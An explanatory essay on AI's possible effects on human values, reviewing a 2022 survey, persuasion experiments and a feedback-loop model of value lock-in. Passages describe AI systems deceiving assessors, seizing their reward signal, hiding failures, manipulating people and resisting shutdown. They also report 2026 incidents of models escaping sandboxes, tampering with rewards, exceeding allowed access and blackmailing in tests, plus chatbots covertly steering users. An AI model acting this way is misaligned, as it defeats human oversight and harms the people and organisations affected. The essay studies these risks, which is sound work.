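# How AI could shape humanity's values and risk locking them in

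## What the 2022 survey says about AI and values

Values are lasting priorities, such as individual liberty or the welfare of animals. They are broader than an opinion on one policy or a verdict on one case, and they change less easily. Talking with artificial intelligence (AI) systems may change people's moral views. If much of humanity relies on a few such systems, values may become more alike and harder to change. A group with powerful enough AI might also impose its own values on society for a very long time.

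In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone discuss some of these possibilities. They worked at two Cambridge research centres, one on the future of intelligence and the other on existential risk, and their paper appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Oxford that August. They reviewed the literature on AI's effects on society and grouped the effects that might last into five areas: science, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, the ways societies form beliefs and solve problems, and values. The paper summarises arguments and contains no new data or probabilities.

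By a long-term impact they mean one that many future generations would feel. Their "far future" starts a surprisingly long time after someone decides to develop or deploy a technology, say 100 years. AI could have such an impact if it did any of the following:

- made a global catastrophe more or less likely, for example by helping someone discover a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people;
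- made premature human extinction more or less likely;
- changed the chance that important aspects of the world become "locked in" for an extremely long time, as under a totalitarian regime that nobody can dislodge;
- caused some other persistent change in how good the world is, such as an end to all disease.

Lock-in, then, can apply to any important feature of the world, and values are only one candidate.

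Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Clarke and Whittlestone take their notion of the far future from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism.

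### The argument from competition

In Section 6 of the paper, on "the values that steer humanity's future", Clarke and Whittlestone argue that competitive pressure has largely determined the course of history, and that deliberate attempts to shape the future have mattered less. A new technology, institution or custom that gives its adopters an advantage will very probably spread, regardless of whether it fits people's values.

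Their fullest example is Tokugawa Japan, which they take from a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe. Japan largely eliminated firearms technology, and a social order under the samurai persisted for more than 200 years, until 1853. Japan then had to take up firearms again to repel the threat of Western colonisation, and it adopted other Western customs and institutions along with them, against the values of the elite that had governed before. Clarke and Whittlestone add two shorter examples. Farming societies produced more food, grew larger and gradually killed off the hunter-gatherers who did not adapt. After the first Industrial Revolution, states that failed to industrialise fell behind so quickly that others had reason to industrialise even if it meant sacrificing values they held.

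Three examples cannot establish how often the pattern holds, and the survey qualifies it with "it seems like". The Japanese case also supports a second reading, that values can set a society's course wherever competition is weak. The elite's preference prevailed for two centuries while no stronger rival pressed on the country, and it gave way when one arrived in 1853. If this reading is right, a technology that removed competition would also remove the force that ended the samurai order. A world government with no outside rivals would not face that force either.

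Clarke and Whittlestone think advanced AI could break the historical pattern in either direction. Humanity, "or at least some subset" of it, might gain "greater control over the future", meaning it would be better able to shape the future according to its own values. Or humanity might lose whatever potential for such control it has.

### Three routes to more control

The most direct route is to weaken competition. Actors who neglect military and economic strength risk losing out to rivals, so everyone spends on it, and some of that spending goes to arms races that leave nobody better off. AI systems that were better than people at making credible commitments could help rivals reach agreements that last. The benefit could continue indefinitely, because later generations could spend the savings on whatever they value most.

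AI might also speed up moral progress (change in moral views for the better), for example by acting as a "Socratic" assistant that helps people reason. Clarke and Whittlestone don't give a standard for "better". They caution that the effect of faster moral progress could "wash out" over time. Edison's invention of the light bulb, for example, may have made no lasting difference, because somebody else would probably have invented it soon after. Faster moral progress would matter in the long run if it came before an irreversible decision, such as one about global institutions or the living conditions of digital people (computer simulations of people in a virtual environment).

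The remaining route is through environmental hazards, which threaten whatever control people have. The survey's example is climate change, where AI could help manage resources better, make variable energy sources easier to rely on, and find new materials for storing energy.

According to the 2022 survey, a future under firmer human control is not necessarily better than one driven by competition. Which is better depends on whose values gain influence and how well those values represent broader interests. For example, a dictatorship that used AI to carry out the dictator's wishes would count as "greater control" for a subset of humanity.

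### Two routes to losing it

The main danger in Section 6 is an AI system that has different goals from humans and is capable enough to take control. Clarke and Whittlestone explain how developers might build one by mistake. Developers train a modern system by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it scores highly on some objective. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the objective was to predict the next word in text from the internet. But a system could learn many different goals and still score highly. For example, it might learn to maximise the contents of the memory cell where its score is stored. It would then have reason to deceive the people assessing it, and eventually to seize the cell and get rid of anyone who might interfere. Systems may even learn goals like this by default when they are simpler to learn than the intended one.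 Clarke and Whittlestone compare this to human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures that pursue food and reproduction instead.

The survey's worked example, about policing, follows a scenario that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2019. Suppose developers train AI systems to minimise the rate of *reported* crime, and a state hands law enforcement over to them. At first, the systems decide faster and better than officers did, and reported crime falls. The state trains fewer people to do the work, so taking it back soon looks too expensive. As the systems grow more capable, however, they keep reported crime falling by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Eventually they may resist any attempt to switch them off or modify their objective, because human control would raise reported crime again, which they were trained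 to prevent.

Competition drives much of this scenario. Those who refuse to automate fall behind competitors who automate, and technology companies lobby against rules that would slow automation down. It is also hard to check what a system has learned. Interpretability, the field that studies this, lagged well behind AI capabilities when Clarke and Whittlestone wrote the survey.

Value erosion, the other route, is the loss of things people care about because competition rewards those who give them up. It can happen even if AI does what people tell it to. People already sacrifice family, love and play to work harder, and nations buy weapons with money that could have gone to schools and hospitals. Biological humans can give up only so much, since they need some minimum of wellbeing to survive and keep competing. Digital people might have no such limit. They could be pressured to edit their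 own preferences to become more productive, and a digital person who kept a fondness for play would lose ground to copies without it. In this scenario, Clarke and Whittlestone write, AI leaves competitive pressure unchanged but "lowers the floor" on how valueless the future could become. They trace the idea to Nick Bostrom, Dafoe and Robin Hanson.

The example assumes that digital people are possible and that they could change their own desires, and neither assumption is defended at length. The mechanism is more general and would apply to any competitor that lacks human needs. Solving alignment would not remove it, because AI systems that serve their owners faithfully still leave those owners competing with one another.

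### Values built into AI systems

"Value lock-in" is the usual name for a point after which the values of powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a narrow range for a very long time. Section 6 does not use the term, and the survey's closest account of the idea comes earlier, in Section 4.2, on power and inequality. There Clarke and Whittlestone consider how a small group might use AI to keep power. The group could use AI surveillance and manipulation to identify and suppress its opponents, or it could build its own values and objectives into powerful AI systems that themselves come to control society. They note that AI systems, unlike human successors, can be programmed to pursue the same goals reliably over a long period.

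That parenthesis is hard to reconcile with the argument in Section 6 that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goal its designers intend. The two claims are consistent only if they describe different stages of progress on alignment. As long as alignment is unsolved, the danger is a future shaped by values that nobody chose. Once it is solved, a group could give AI systems its own values and expect those values to last. Progress on alignment therefore reduces one of the survey's risks but makes another possible, and the net effect depends on who controls the systems.

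Clarke and Whittlestone do not discuss whether chatbots make people's values more alike. ChatGPT came out almost four months after the conference. The closest they come, also in Section 4.2, is to say that Western values, including individualism and trust in abstract rules, came to dominate large parts of the world because the societies that held them were economically and militarily "successful". They use this as a historical analogy for a slow takeover by the most advanced actors in AI. When they discuss AI and persuasion in Section 5, they worry about the opposite outcome, that rival groups with persuasive AI tools could split the world into isolated communities that hardly talk to each other.

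### The open questions, four years on

The section on values ends with questions, including how difficult alignment will be. An experiment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, partly answers this one. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated to get a reward or could have. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, which is close to the memory-cell example of 2022. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

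The experiment gives a concrete example of the fear described in the survey. It suggests that careful training helps, but also shows how much care is needed. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than a tenth of them for problems such as cheating or broken tasks. It had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. In separate work, Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing blackmail in simulated tests, which leading models had resorted to in earlier tests.

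Another question is whether there will be "warning shots", by which Clarke and Whittlestone mean small-scale catastrophes caused by AI systems that do not do what their designers want. These could prompt more research on alignment. In 2022, they wrote that AI failures looked like "amusing anecdotes" because AI systems had little power over decisions.

That description no longer fits. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* gave examples from the company's own tests and daily work. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and rated the cases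 as much less severe than others it had already disclosed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in a test of its own. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of that test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In its August post, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: they explained away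 evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second fault resembles the police example but is milder.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, even a small one, so they don't meet the survey's definition, but they did spur people to act. Late in September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It was the company's second pause in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any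 reinforcement learning (training by reward) run on a frontier model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from training to release, including sandboxes for models still in research and close monitoring of models its staff use.

It is harder to say how much of the new effort the incidents caused. In April, before it knew of any of the break-ins, Anthropic began a drive that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The pauses and the new monitoring of tests, however, came after the break-ins.

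They also ask what governance could avert catastrophe if alignment is very hard and no warning comes, and what could prevent value erosion. Section 6 proposes no tools for either. The closest idea now under discussion is for developers to slow down together, so that none of them falls behind by being cautious. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for this as soon as possible, and OpenAI has promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The obstacle is the one the survey started from. President Trump agreed in September to share information on AI dangers with China, but Condon also quotes him refusing to put "on brakes" because the United States is ahead and means to stay there. Even if governments agreed on a pace, that would restrain only the race to build AI. Value erosion would come from competition among the states,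 firms or digital people that live with AI afterwards, and no comparable proposal for limiting that competition is under discussion.

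## How talking to AI changes people's moral views

A conversation with a chatbot could change someone's judgement of one case, their opinion on a policy, or a lasting value. For example, it could change whether they think a manager was wrong to promote a relative who performs badly, whether they think the law should stop public bodies from hiring officials' relatives, or how much they care about fairness compared with loyalty to family. Most experiments on AI's influence have measured judgements or opinions.

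### The Socratic assistant

Clarke and Whittlestone mention the hope that AI could speed up moral progress by helping people reason. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers set out how this might work in "Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement" (2020). Others had proposed assistants that take a set of values from the programmer or the user and tell the user which action fits those values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) objects to such assistants because people's values keep changing and often aren't explicit. Lara and Deckers want an assistant with no moral position of its own. According to *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (2024), it would ask questions, provide information and expose flaws in users' arguments so that they develop their own values and reasoning.

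A real dilemma from the website Reddit shows what this could involve. A 23-year-old man covers half the rent on his family's home and is the main carer for his younger sibling, who has a learning disability. The family's money problems are growing, but he has already signed a lease on a place two hours away. Suppose he also tells the assistant that an aunt has offered to help, and that he signed the day after a quarrel. The assistant might then do the following:

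- It finds evidence, such as the cost of breaking the tenancy and the paid care his sibling could get.
- It clarifies concepts. He says that leaving would mean "abandoning" his family, and it asks whether he could live elsewhere and still support them.
- It checks his argument. He says he must stay because nobody else can look after his sibling, and it reminds him of the aunt.
- It points out his limitations. Since he signed just after a quarrel, it suggests that he think again when he is calmer.
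- Once he has decided, it helps him carry out the decision, for example by planning how the family will cover his share of the rent.

Any of these steps could also steer him. The assistant has to choose which facts to look up and which weak arguments to challenge. If it questions only his reasons for staying, he may well leave, even though it never recommended that, and believe that he reached the decision alone.

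*AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), a critique of the proposal, notes that Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to assess whether the user's judgement is ethically plausible, because sound moral judgement takes more than facts and logic. To do this, the assistant needs some view of what is plausible, which brings moral content into a supposedly neutral system. If the young man concludes that he owes his sibling nothing and the assistant calls this implausible, it has taken a side on family duty.

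Two years before that critique, Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argued that rules about how the dialogue proceeds can keep the assistant neutral between values. He values autonomy, which he defines as endorsing one's values after thinking about them and having the self-control to act on them. He therefore rejects nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a particular moral stance, because these bypass their reasoning. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

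By this standard the plausibility check may be acceptable, because the young man can ask why his conclusion is implausible and reject the answer. The standard works less well for the assistant's choice of what to discuss, because he can't inspect a consideration that the assistant never raised.

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to an AI improves moral reasoning, using 217 university students in 93 small groups. Each group discussed whether a self-driving car should put its passengers first, protect pedestrians, or treat all lives equally. Some groups had three students, while others had two students and an agent built on GPT-5, which posed as a person and either supported or challenged its teammates.

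Students with a supportive AI teammate made more claims backed by reasons or qualified with conditions. A challenging AI teammate slightly widened the range of moral concerns that came up. But the students rarely changed their final decision, which depended mainly on their initial position. Jin and colleagues measured the quality of students' arguments and their judgement on one case, both within a brief task.

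People who argue better with an AI's help may not reason better without it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's version of this worry, that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. A fuller test of Lara and Deckers's idea would give the students a new dilemma some weeks later, with no AI in the group.

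### A shift in values that faded within minutes

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested an assistant much like the Socratic one and measured participants' values. In their preregistered experiment, 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, including the one about the 23-year-old. After each dilemma, they answered 19 items from a standard values questionnaire, rating how much they resembled the person described in each.

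AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The model was instructed to be a "thinking partner" and not to advocate any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The prompt named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

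The questionnaire sorts values into four groups: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which includes personal achievement, conservation (CO), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (ST), which includes concern for others. Rahman and colleagues first subtracted each person's average rating, so that only the relative importance of the values counted. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

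personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

The weights are the number of items in each group. A positive score means someone puts personal concerns ahead of social ones. Rahman and colleagues measured the effect of a conversation as the change in this score from the first dilemma to the second, minus the change among people who had only read the text.

Personal focus, measured by a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 6, rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These are small-to-medium effects (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The increase came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and participants did not report caring much less about other people. The effect had disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes. The remaining differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none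 was statistically significant.

People's answers to a values questionnaire changed, but their lasting values probably did not. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's overall ranking of values, which shifts slowly over years, from the priorities that are active during a particular decision. Their experiment changed those priorities. Even a change that lasts a few minutes could matter if someone makes an important decision in that time, such as signing a tenancy agreement.

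Three different models moved people in the same direction without recommending anything, which casts doubt on the idea of a neutral assistant. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' leanings are responsible, because earlier tests found that the models tend to express the values of rich Western societies. But people who talked to an AI spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read the text, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of extra time to think. Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict how far their priorities moved, so asking users whether they trust or like an assistant would be a poor way to detect this kind of influence.

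Changes in people's reported values can last longer when an intervention targets those values. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise without AI whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

### Judgements on single cases

Older experiments looked at direct moral advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgement of that case whether or not it came with reasons. This is discouraging for Lara and Deckers's proposal, which relies on reasons to influence people's judgement.

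*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found effects that lasted longer. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, including the manager's promotion of a relative. They then discussed eight scenarios with chatbots. In four of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

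Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of scenarios that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

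The design is also a problem because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way by chance when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. An experiment that also pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing.

Despite the title, these are judgements on single cases, and someone can come to see one manager's favouritism as less serious while still caring about fairness as much as before. The chatbot had no consistent effect even on how severely participants wanted to punish the same wrongdoers.

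### Opinions on policy

The largest experiments concern policy opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a stance on UK policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

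In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, and professional canvassers by about 7. AI lost its advantage over the debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed. AI seems to be more persuasive because it can deliver more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted this way. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

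The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of AI's effect on opinions remained after one month.

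Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a political issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

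Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

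The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. In both, an open conversation about a policy had a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such a sustained exchange is hard to reproduce outside a paid study. The covert chatbot could argue its case only when its topic came up, so its small effect may reflect a lack of opportunities as much as any resistance to hidden argument.

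The finding is less reassuring for moral advice, because people who bring a dilemma to a chatbot have started the conversation themselves and are paying attention. Whether the chatbot changes their views may depend on its instructions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model told to argue for one side changed people's political opinions, while a model that only gave information had no detectable effect.

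### Why opinions and donations are poor evidence about values

People's opinions on a policy depend on their beliefs about facts as well as their values. Someone who cares about poor tenants might support rent controls, then oppose them after hearing a dozen claims that they reduce the supply of housing, while still caring about tenants just as much. Since AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying claims, many of the shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured could reflect changes in factual beliefs rather than in values.

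People can also donate more without changing their values. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to explain what individual gifts achieve, which could lead someone who already cared about children to give more. Opinions and actions don't always change together either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, but according to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier work shows that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A change in someone's stated opinion is therefore an unreliable guide to what they will do, and even less reliable as a guide to what they value.

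To show that a value had changed, researchers would need to see the shift in decisions the conversation didn't cover, and still see it months later with no AI present. Rahman and colleagues call for longer follow-ups, measures of behaviour and studies of repeated use, which could show whether small shifts add up.

A small effect on people's opinions also doesn't show that their values are safe. Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, but their result concerns opinions about only one economic policy. A chatbot might make its users slightly more ambitious each year without changing their views on that policy.

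## Whether AI makes values more alike and harder to change

A small push on people's values matters more if it reaches many people and moves them the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one for every seven people on Earth.

The concern is that a few models with similar values will advise very many people, whose values will then grow more alike. Researchers call this homogenisation. Developers then train new models on the writing and ratings of people whom earlier models have influenced. This loop could cause entrenchment, meaning that values become harder to change, though not necessarily permanent. A population could hold similar values and still revise them readily, so evidence of homogenisation is not by itself evidence of entrenchment.

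### Where a model's values come from

Developers choose some of a model's values deliberately. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how the companies' models should behave and which aims take priority when they conflict. The companies train their models to follow these documents, for instance by rewarding answers that fit them. If a company rewrote a paragraph on how firmly its chatbot should state moral opinions, it could therefore change the advice very many people get.

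Other values come from the training data. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews studies in which models' default moral and cultural views resemble those of the United States and English-speaking Protestant countries. One reason is that people in some parts of the world write much more of the internet than people in others.

### How alike different companies' models are

AI models from three companies tend to favour similar values in everyday dilemmas. For *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues collected 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, each with two options. GPT-4o labelled each option with the main value behind it. In one dilemma, it labelled moving to a city as fulfilment and staying in a small town as stability. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each chose an option. When the two options' values belonged to different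 categories, all three models tended to put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection.

This fits the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which conversations with three companies' models briefly moved people towards personal concerns. But Chen and colleagues' score compares values with one another and doesn't compare models with people, so human advisers might have favoured growth in these dilemmas too.

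Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models from six companies. The models first rated abstract statements, such as that everyone should have equal opportunities. They then answered questions in which two values conflicted, such as security and independence in a government plan for mass surveillance. On average across ten basic values, 7.8 of the ten models changed a value's priority in the same direction. If every model had moved at random, the average would have been about 6.2, so the models agreed more than chance would predict, but only loosely. All ten gave benevolence more weight in the conflicts than in the ratings. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, because a value can gain weight and still rank below another.

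*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared their answers, on ten scales, with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Leading closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, were on average 0.98 units from the human mean, compared with a human baseline of 0.53. The paper concludes that advanced models converge on a narrow core of values outside the normal human range.

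Their own table is less uniform than that, and models can all be far from the average person without being close to each other. The table sorts people into five types and gives the nearest type for each of 12 closed models. Nine models, including all six from OpenAI, are nearest to a type made up of people who prize excitement, power and independence, about a tenth of those surveyed. The six models from other companies split evenly. DeepSeek's model, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are nearest to the same type as OpenAI's, while Doubao 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are nearest to a type made up of more conventional people who value power but not excitement, so the two Anthropic models are in different groups.

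The evidence that models choose the same words is stronger. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, usually eight times. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. Parikh notes that a reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues challenges that result. In the reanalysis, 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers counted as similar, although some excess similarity remained.

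The fact that models name the same tree is weak evidence about their values. Parikh cites one more relevant result, from a dashboard that shows models ranking things almost identically when they have to choose between them.

The people who use these models can become more alike in what they write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that when writers get ideas from a language model, readers rate their stories as more creative individually but more similar as a set. This is evidence about ideas, and the research did not measure whether the writers' values converged.

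Models' values also change between releases. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found different value profiles in successive versions of the same model family. If people just adopted the current models' values, their values would shift again with the next release. Entrenchment would require something more, such as a feedback loop in which models learn people's views and repeat them back.

### How a feedback loop could fix a false belief

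*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. It uses "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent, which is a much weaker claim than that values could stay fixed for millions of years.

Suppose 100 people and one AI want to know how far rent controls reduce the supply of housing. At each step:

1. Each person gets a new piece of noisy evidence and averages it with their earlier evidence. This is their private average.
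2. The AI reads everyone's combined view from the previous step and merges them with its own evidence. It multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ1, its trust in that person.
3. Each person merges their private average with the AI's previous view, multiplying the AI's stated confidence by λ2, their trust in the AI. The result is their new combined view.

Trust of 1 means taking the other side's confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it.

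The error is in the third step. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views. They therefore count their own beliefs twice and become too confident. The AI learns from these overconfident views and passes them on, and people count them again.

With N − 1 users and one AI, each round trip multiplies the confidence already in circulation by

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

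because the AI takes a share λ1 from each of the N − 1 users, and each user takes back a share λ2 of the total. Two cases with 100 users show why the number 1 matters:

- If trust is 0.09 each way, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. After ten round trips, only about 12% of any recycled confidence remains. New evidence keeps its influence, and the group finds the truth.
- If trust is 0.11 each way, the product is 1.21. After ten round trips, recycled confidence has grown almost sevenfold. It keeps growing exponentially, while genuine evidence accumulates at a steady rate. The group becomes certain of an answer that reflects chance errors in the early evidence, and later evidence is too weak to correct it.

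According to the theorem, when the product exceeds 1, the probability that people's combined views settle on the truth is zero. (The paper prints the theorem with the symbol for the private average, but the proof concerns the combined view.) Each private average still converges on the truth, so everyone in the misled group would eventually have the right answer if they ignored the AI.

Under the formula, the result for a popular chatbot depends heavily on how λ1 changes as the number of users grows, and nobody has measured that for a real chatbot. With 1.2 billion users, trust of 0.00003 each way would be enough for the group to go wrong. Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the danger is almost unavoidable, because people tend to put less trust in each member of a larger group, and the same could be true of an AI. If the AI divides its trust equally among users, so that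 λ1 is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and the product is λ2. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the AI's view more than their own.

### The simulation and the WildChat data

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, and an "authority" that read their opinions and reported back. The four topics included whether population decline is good for young people and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Opinions were placed on a scale from 0 to 1, and on each topic they converged near one end. In the Ginsburg run, they started in two camps with an average close to the middle, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9.

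The set-up made agreement likely. Qiu and colleagues told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, told them how much to trust it, and forbade them to answer that the issue was complex. No new evidence arrived during the debate, and the same model played every role. The simulation shows that the loop can produce consensus in simulated conversations as well as in equations, but it can't show how often real users would behave this way.

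For evidence from real users, they turned to WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that came up in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured variety as

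variety = 1 − log(average of T / S) / log(T)

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and S is the number on the smallest branch that holds both members of a randomly chosen pair. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of a thousand, variety is 0.5. It is 1 if all pairs are unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Overall, the variety of value-laden concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, though they doubt this explains the difference for value-laden concepts.

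They then checked whether the trend bent suddenly on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend is some evidence that the update caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates for which they had data. The result for the last GPT-3.5 update was weaker, and one of the alternative measures gave a result in the opposite direction.

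A further check followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language, date and length of conversation. Updates were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two, not including the main measure (p = 0.07). Because the six measures use overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

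Even a real drop after an update may not come from the feedback loop. A new version might be better at some tasks or refuse more requests, and either could change what people ask about without their beliefs passing through the training data. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run. One useful trial would give some users a model trained on recent conversations and others a model trained without those conversations.

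### From beliefs and messages to values

Messages can become less varied while people's values remain as varied as before. During an election, for example, many more people might ask about abortion law, which would make their messages more alike even if they disagreed about abortion as much as ever. Conversely, people could come to share a moral view while still writing about many subjects. The data are also from 2023 and 2024, and the models and the ways people use them have changed greatly since then.

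The mathematical model has a different gap, because it assumes that evidence gradually reveals a true answer, and moral questions may not have one. A natural way to adapt it is to suppose that each person's experience and reflection point to a different answer. Qiu and colleagues do not do this, but under their equations, with 100 users and trust of 0.05 each way, people's own experience would end up with 71% of the weight in their combined views. With trust of 0.09, it would have only 17%, and the AI's view would supply the rest.

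People's values would be much more alike in the second case, even though the product is below 1. But people would still respond to new experience, so their values would not be entrenched. In this version of the model, homogenisation is the nearer risk because it sets in gradually, at levels of trust too low to make a consensus self-sustaining.

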